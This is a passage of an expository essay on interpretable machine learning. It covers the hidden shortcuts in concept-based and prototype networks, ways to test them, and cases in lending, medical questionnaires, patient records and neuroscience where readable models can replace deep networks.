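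That is true of the last step, but the scores and similarities still come from a deep network. A "consolidation" score could respond to the marker of a portable X-ray machine instead of the lungs. The doctor would then see a sensible finding and a sensible sum, but not the shortcut that produced the score. If the designers train both steps together, the network may also use small differences in the score to pass on information unrelated to consolidation.

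People have to guess which features the network used to match an image to a prototype. Rudin describes the bird example tentatively, writing that one prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head" with a typical one. The network may have matched the colour, the texture or the blur of the photograph. As with Grad-CAM, a position in the last layers can also depend on a much larger part of the image than the patch shown.

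These parts need the same tests as a post hoc explanation, such as adding the marker to a healthy X-ray. For a prototype, researchers can change a patch's colour without changing its shape and see whether the similarity falls. For a concept-based network, they can replace the scores with radiologists' findings. If the diagnosis becomes much less accurate, the scores probably contained information besides the findings.

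### Where a readable model is a real alternative

In lending, a readable model is worth trying whenever a few dozen meaningful inputs carry most of the information. The bank can train an additive model on the same data as its complex one and compare the losses each would cause, which would also answer supervisors who ask it to consider simpler models. If the readable model's losses are only slightly higher, the bank can use it and get each input's exact contribution for its refusal notices. If there are hundreds of overlapping inputs, the bank should first check how much accuracy remains when it combines them.

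Questionnaires suit even simpler models. Rudin describes an algorithm that searches for a short scoring sheet with whole-number points, balancing errors against the number of items. Researchers used it to help develop a World Health Organization screening questionnaire for adult attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. A clinician can add up such a score by hand and see which answers produced it.

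An additive model makes most sense for patient records when doctors can review every term before anyone uses the model. If it has thousands of inputs, doctors can check the largest terms for each patient but will probably miss a rare dangerous one.

For scans, recorded speech and free text, no model that can be read directly can fully replace deep learning yet, because the hard part is turning pixels, sounds or sentences into findings. The depression system that sorted quotations by symptom still needed a language model to choose the quotations. A readable last step can help a clinician check such findings, but only after someone has tested what in the input affects them.

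Brain researchers can often use a linear decoder and read every weight in it, but a suppressor variable can still mislead them about where the brain signal comes from.
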